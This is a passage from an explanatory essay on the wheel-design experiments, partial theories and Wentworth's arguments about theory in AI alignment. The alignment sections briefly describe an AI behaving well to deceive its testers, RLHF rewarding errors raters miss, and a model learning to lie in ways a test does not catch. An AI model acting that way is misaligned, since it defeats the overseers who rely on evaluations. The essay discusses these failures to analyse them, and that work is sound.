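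Payoffs rose over the generations in all three groups. In the first experiment, where a trial could earn up to 40 pence, the gain per generation was 1.23 pence with the wheel, 1.61 with the sliders and 1.29 with random payoffs. In the second, the gains were 0.74, 1.01 and 0.97 pence. None of the six intervals includes zero. Because there was nothing to understand with random payoffs, the evidence for improvement without understanding doesn't depend on a test of what people know, which makes it stronger than the evidence from the original experiment.

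People earned more from sliders with the wheel's payoffs, which could be understood, than from sliders with random ones. In the first experiment the estimated difference was 10.95 pence (interval 6.93 to 14.87). Some of this was luck, because many people began with symmetrical settings. On the wheel these are balanced and always roll, and they paid 22.6 pence on average, compared with 8.44 for unbalanced settings. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore made the right-hand weight twice as heavy as the others and asked for the slowest wheel that would still get down the track. This removed the advantage of symmetrical settings, and the difference fell to 3.86 pence (interval 1.83 to 5.95).

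Saral and colleagues credit this difference to causal reasoning, but the design can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of an easier search. With the wheel's payoffs, settings close to a good one are often good too. A simple program that moved one slider by one mark and kept any improvement would benefit from this without any theory. With random payoffs, it would gain nothing from searching near a good setting. The 3.86 pence may therefore include some gains from the "dumb" optimization that Wentworth describes.

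The comparison between the wheel and the sliders is a more useful test of the valley, since the payoffs were identical. People who saw a wheel brought hunches about it. In the first experiment they were more likely to begin with the top and right weights further out, which helps a wheel to start, and in the second they leaned towards designs that slow it down. These hunches are partial theories that people who saw only sliders could not have had, yet they did not measurably help or hurt. The estimated difference in payoff was 1.05 pence in favour of the wheel in the first experiment (interval −1.73 to 3.85) and 0.43 in the second (interval −1.79 to 2.60), and neither group improved reliably faster than the other.

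People in the slider group could still form theories, such as that low settings gave better results. By the end they were choosing the same kinds of settings as the people who had watched the wheel. But they had no physics to start from, and of all the groups in these experiments that worked on the real problem, they were probably the closest to having no theory.

In the second experiment, the people with a causal structure to exploit gained most of their advantage in the first three generations and then levelled off. Saral and colleagues argue that a rough causal model helps people find the largest gains when they have little idea what a good solution looks like. Close to the best design, only fine adjustments are left, and a rough model can't predict their effects. At that stage, people often made the design they had inherited worse before improving it, if they improved it at all.

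The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the layout of settings in the second experiment could also have produced the pattern. The best-paying settings were among many that paid nothing because the wheel wouldn't roll, so people ran a greater risk of choosing one of those as they improved. In the first experiment, where the best settings were away from those that failed, the advantage lasted to the end.

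Even if the explanation is right, it describes a plateau like the one Derex had suggested years earlier, which is milder than a valley. People with a partial theory start ahead, and their lead stops growing. A valley would require people without a theory to keep improving and overtake them, and there was no sign of that in five generations of five trials.

### More than two variables

The Lille researchers had expected partial theories to be harmful in problems with many variables, such as designing a bow. Changing the string to make the arrow faster may also increase vibration and make the bow worse overall. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes research by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood, who interviewed skilled bow makers among the Hadza, a foraging people who rely on bows for their living. The bow makers understood only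 some of the mechanical trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on the study, the results suggest that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

The Hadza bow makers therefore have partial theories of a complicated object and make bows good enough to hunt for a living. That doesn't rule out a valley of bad theory, because there were no bow makers without theories to compare them with, and custom may keep them from acting on their mistaken beliefs. To test this in a laboratory, an experimenter would need a device with perhaps six or eight interacting variables, and would randomly assign participants theories about one or two of them.

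## What the idea implies for research and for AI alignment

Wentworth returned to the wheel experiment in 2019 in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, which links to the 2018 post. There he uses the wheel to discuss when a theory is worth the effort of building, and does not repeat the claim that groups without theories did better. From 2022 he made a related case for theory in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

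### Theory as an investment

A gears-level model describes a system's inner parts and how they interact. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *gears level*, the variables in such a model are so closely connected that it is hard to imagine one being different while the rest stay the same. Wentworth contrasts these models with black-box methods, in which people try different inputs and keep what works without looking inside the system.

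His first example is a maze. People usually solve one by trying a path and turning back at dead ends. They could instead look for a chain of walls that crosses the whole maze and has only one opening. Any route from one side of the chain to the other must pass through that opening. Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for a single trip, but it speeds up every later trip.

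Suppose a model takes *C* hours to build, and each new problem then takes *a* hours to solve instead of *b* hours by trial and error. Building the model saves time overall once the number of problems exceeds *C*/(*b* − *a*). If working out the wheel's equations took ten hours, using them took almost no time, and trial and error took 20 minutes per wheel, the equations would save time after about 30 different wheels.

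The students in Lille had only one wheel, so they had little reason to put effort into understanding it. Wentworth predicts that people would be more likely to gain understanding if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps. The experiments in Lille, Gothenburg and Toulouse don't test this prediction, because each participant worked on a single wheel.

The post also contains a better example of a valley than the wheel. Manioc, a root crop from South America, contains cyanide, and the people who traditionally ate it removed the poison with slow preparation methods, though they could not have explained the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without these methods, which seemed pointless, and people who ate a lot of it over many years became ill. Wentworth calls this a warning against throwing away black-box knowledge just because nobody can explain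 it. The example also fits his valley, since people with the partial theory that manioc was an easily grown food did worse than people who followed custom. With a fuller theory, scientists can test new recipes for cyanide and breed safer plants.

An investment that hasn't paid off yet is a milder problem than a valley, where a partial theory does harm. Wentworth says a gears-level approach to financial trading probably won't make money until very late in its development. Traders who take that approach lose time, but their half-finished model does no damage unless they start trading on it. The investment argument would therefore hold even if partial theories never hurt anyone.

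It does need some assurance that the model will eventually be good enough. In *When Gears Go Wrong*, mr-hire mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought the rationalist community was too quick to assume that gears are a good investment. In *Theory, Search, and Learning* (2024), the management scholar Sorenson likewise argues that a theory changes how people explore possible solutions, and that whether it helps them depends on more than how well it predicts.

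### Failures that people can't see

The 2019 post mentions neural networks only as a black-box way of analysing data. Wentworth brought the question to alignment in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. He argues that if this process works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so the worlds in which AI kills people are mostly ones where it fails. He concludes that reducing the risk means concentrating on the problems the process can't solve.

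Trial and error works only when people can notice and survive the failures. Two familiar worries are that AI might become dangerous so suddenly that the first design has to be right, and that an AI might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth spends most of the post on less exotic failures.

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they respond by making the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more common, has the same flaw. This training fixes some problems, but it also favours mistakes that raters systematically overlook, which the AI's developers won't see.

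People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage and never thinks to ask whether it can be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm.

The wheel had none of these problems. The screen showed the speed after every trial, the participants wanted speed, and a bad wheel cost them a euro or two. Alignment work resembles the wheel when researchers choose a failure they can measure, such as how often a model lies when answering a fixed set of questions, and adjust the training until the number falls. They can make rapid progress without knowing why the model lies. But the measurement covers only the lies the questions bring out, and the number could fall because the model has learned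 to lie in ways the test doesn't catch.

Wentworth is convincing on his central point, that more trials don't help with a problem nobody notices. The advice he draws from it is less convincing, partly because it assumes that developers will solve the ordinary problems anyway, and a company in a hurry might not. It also doesn't follow that people need theory in particular. In *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly posts on how he hopes to solve alignment, he accepts that progress could also come from experiments on a related system or from new ways to detect problems. Better measuring instruments would let developers work on part of alignment by trial and error, much as participants in the experiment improved the wheel.

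### What makes a partial theory dangerous

Wentworth explains why he wants theory in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which defends research into questions such as what it means for something to optimize or to have a goal. The post starts from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. In his example story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel.

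He thinks a good enough definition can escape this. Suppose engineers worry that a device gives away secret signals by radio, and they make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the secret ones. A clever adversary may still learn something. If a secret number *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the device broadcasts *X*², the correlation is exactly zero, yet anyone listening can tell whether *X* is 0. The engineers should have required zero mutual information, a measure of everything that one signal reveals about another:

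*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is zero only when the two signals are independent. For *X* and *X*² it is about 0.92 bits. Wentworth calls a definition that still works under this kind of pressure a True Name, and alignment researchers who share his approach hope to find True Names for concepts such as goals and human values.

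Zero correlation is a partial theory of secrecy. Mutual information is a complete theory for the radio signal, but neither covers an adversary who measures the device's power use. Wentworth admits that people sometimes get by without the theory. One-time pads, a method of encryption, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, and couldn't easily tell which parts of a method mattered.

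The 2023 *The Plan* contains a more exact statement of when an imperfect theory is safe. Let *U*(*x*) be the true value of a design *x*, and *P*(*x*) the value that a theory predicts for it. If the two never differ by more than *ε*, the design that looks best according to the theory is within 2*ε* of the best possible one. To see why, call the theory's favourite design *f* and the truly best design *b*. Since *P*(*f*) is at least as large as *P*(*b*),

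*U*(*b*) − *U*(*f*) ≤ [*U*(*b*) − *P*(*b*)] + [*P*(*f*) − *U*(*f*)]

and neither bracket can exceed *ε*. Wentworth concludes that approximation does little harm as long as it holds everywhere, and that trouble comes when a theory fails completely in some region and the search for the best design leads there.

The inequality also explains much of what happened with the wheel. The only errors that matter are how much a theory underestimates the best design and how much it overestimates the design it ranks first. A theory that covers only inertia is badly wrong about many unbalanced wheels, but the design it ranks first is the compact wheel, which is fast. The centre-of-mass theory, taken literally, predicts that the weights should go at the ends of the spokes, where a wheel can stall before it completes a turn. A partial theory is therefore most dangerous when people follow it to an untried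 extreme, and a powerful AI that optimizes for a flawed goal would pursue that goal to such an extreme.

### Alignment theories are partial too

Wentworth says his theory of alignment is unfinished. *The Plan* (2025) concentrates on natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds will form the same concepts because the world lends itself to certain summaries. In his standard example, a gas, collisions between molecules quickly erase almost all the details of their motion, so anyone predicting the gas soon needs only its energy, its volume and the number of particles. Wentworth hopes to use such results to find human concepts inside an AI and direct the AI towards a good one. He thinks his mathematics so far may be the first rigorous piece of the theory, and he doesn't yet know what the next piece will look like.

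Wentworth defends theoretical work by observing that engineering tends to go well where the underlying theory is already solid, and that brute-force iteration usually fails unless theory has narrowed the search. The wheel is a small counterexample. People improved it without inheriting any theory, but it had only 20,736 configurations. With eight weights instead of four, there would be about 430 million, and a few dozen trials would test a much smaller share of them.

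The valley is a problem for this defence. Participants who pushed the weights too far out could see the wheel stall and then pull the weights back in. Wentworth recommends theory most where such feedback is missing, which is also where people with a partial theory are least likely to discover that it is partial. If he is right that iteration fails there, a mistaken theory of alignment could go uncorrected for the same reasons.

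Two commenters on the 2025 *The Plan* think this may be happening. One compares it to the mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who went straight from a few examples to a general theory. This commenter recommends studying particular concepts in detail and generalizing slowly, but admits to not having followed the research closely since summer 2024. The other thinks Wentworth understands some toy cases a little better and has mistaken this for being close to a definitive theory. This commenter compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy.

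A related complaint is that very general theories can't be shown to be wrong. A LessWrong reader raised this with Wentworth in 2021, after he predicted that bacteria would not waste energy by turning one chemical into another and back. If they did this, he wrote, it probably served a useful function that nobody yet understood. To the reader, this sounded like a theory that could survive any result. Wentworth answered that biologists could look for the function, and that finding none would count heavily against the theory. This would test the theory if somebody set a limit on how long to keep looking.

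Wentworth also sees this danger in his own field. In *The Plan* (2023), he warns that inexperienced theorists go wrong mainly by inventing convenient mathematical definitions, and he describes how one of his own theories failed a test. He wanted a procedure that could find an agent's model of the world inside a physical system. He tried a simplified version on equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move towards food, and the answer was extremely unstable because the definition left too much open. He concluded that people rely on further constraints to recognize an agent, which his definition had omitted. The definition might have continued to seem reasonable if he had not done the calculation.

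The essay *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that researchers should first deliberately produce small, contained examples of deception and other dangerous behaviour in current models, measure them, and then build a theory from the results. It grants that theory would let alignment methods carry over to much more capable systems, but holds that theory in the history of science has needed a huge base of evidence and constant contact with practice. The disagreement with Wentworth is therefore mostly about whether theory or evidence should come first. Who is right depends on whether deception in today's models is enough like deception in future ones for the measurements to remain useful.

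Past results alone cannot settle that question. In the dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme dismisses all theory and points out that every investor so far has received 144% of their money after two years. The spokesperson also relies on a theory, that the future will resemble the past, and an investor who understands where the money comes from will do better. Someone with a bad theory can be just as confident as that investor, but an observer can tell them apart if both write down their predictions before the next result arrives.

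### Neurons and the search for better units

Interpretability research, which studies how neural networks produce their answers, may contain an example of an inherited theory narrowing exploration. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the long-standing point that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons. Researchers had therefore turned to other units, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that re-describe a model's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

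Arora and colleagues went back to the neurons in one type of language model layer and found that they are as sparse a set of units as the autoencoder features, so a researcher doesn't need an unusually large number of them to describe the circuit behind a behaviour. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

The inherited view was true, since concepts and neurons don't have to match. But researchers may have treated it as a reason to expect little from neurons, much as participants given a true sentence about the centre of mass pushed the weights too far. It is unclear whether this slowed the field down, because there was no second field to compare with, and work on autoencoders may have taught researchers things they would not have learned from neurons.

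The result also doesn't show that neurons are the right units. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth lists neurons among several units researchers picked because they are simple to measure. He thinks people should discover the natural units instead of choosing them. A set of neurons could be sparse and still divide up the network's concepts badly.

### Working with a partial theory

Nearly all research uses partial theories, so Wentworth's advice to abandon them is of limited use to researchers. The wheel experiments and the arguments about alignment support some more modest habits.

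Researchers could pass on observations along with theories. Ben Pace's comment on the 2018 post endorses spreading observations instead of theories. In Lille, the two wheels that people passed on with a theory were probably often examples of it. A more useful note would include a wheel that the theory can't explain. Nobody has tested such notes, and the choice of wheels made no detectable difference in Gothenburg, where people passed on either their best two or their last two.

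Researchers can also calculate what a theory predicts before trusting it, as Wentworth did with the bacteria. This is harder when the theory is stated in words. "Keep the weights close to the axle" does not imply any particular speed, so almost any reasonably fast wheel seems to confirm it. If someone adds that two wheels with the same moment of inertia should be equally fast, an experiment could prove them wrong.

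That prediction leads to a third habit, varying whatever the theory implies is unimportant. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (Wentworth, 2019) describes something similar in gears-level drug research, holding some factors constant while changing others to learn which ones act through which. Someone who believes the inertia theory could turn the best wheel configuration upside down, so that the heavy side starts at the bottom left instead of the top right. This leaves the moment of inertia unchanged, but on the earlier estimates of the wheel's mass and rod size, the original configuration rolls down the track and the inverted one doesn't start.

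The test takes one trial out of five, and the participant would expect to learn nothing from it and probably earn nothing for it. A laboratory that wants people to run such tests has to pay for some trials regardless of the result.
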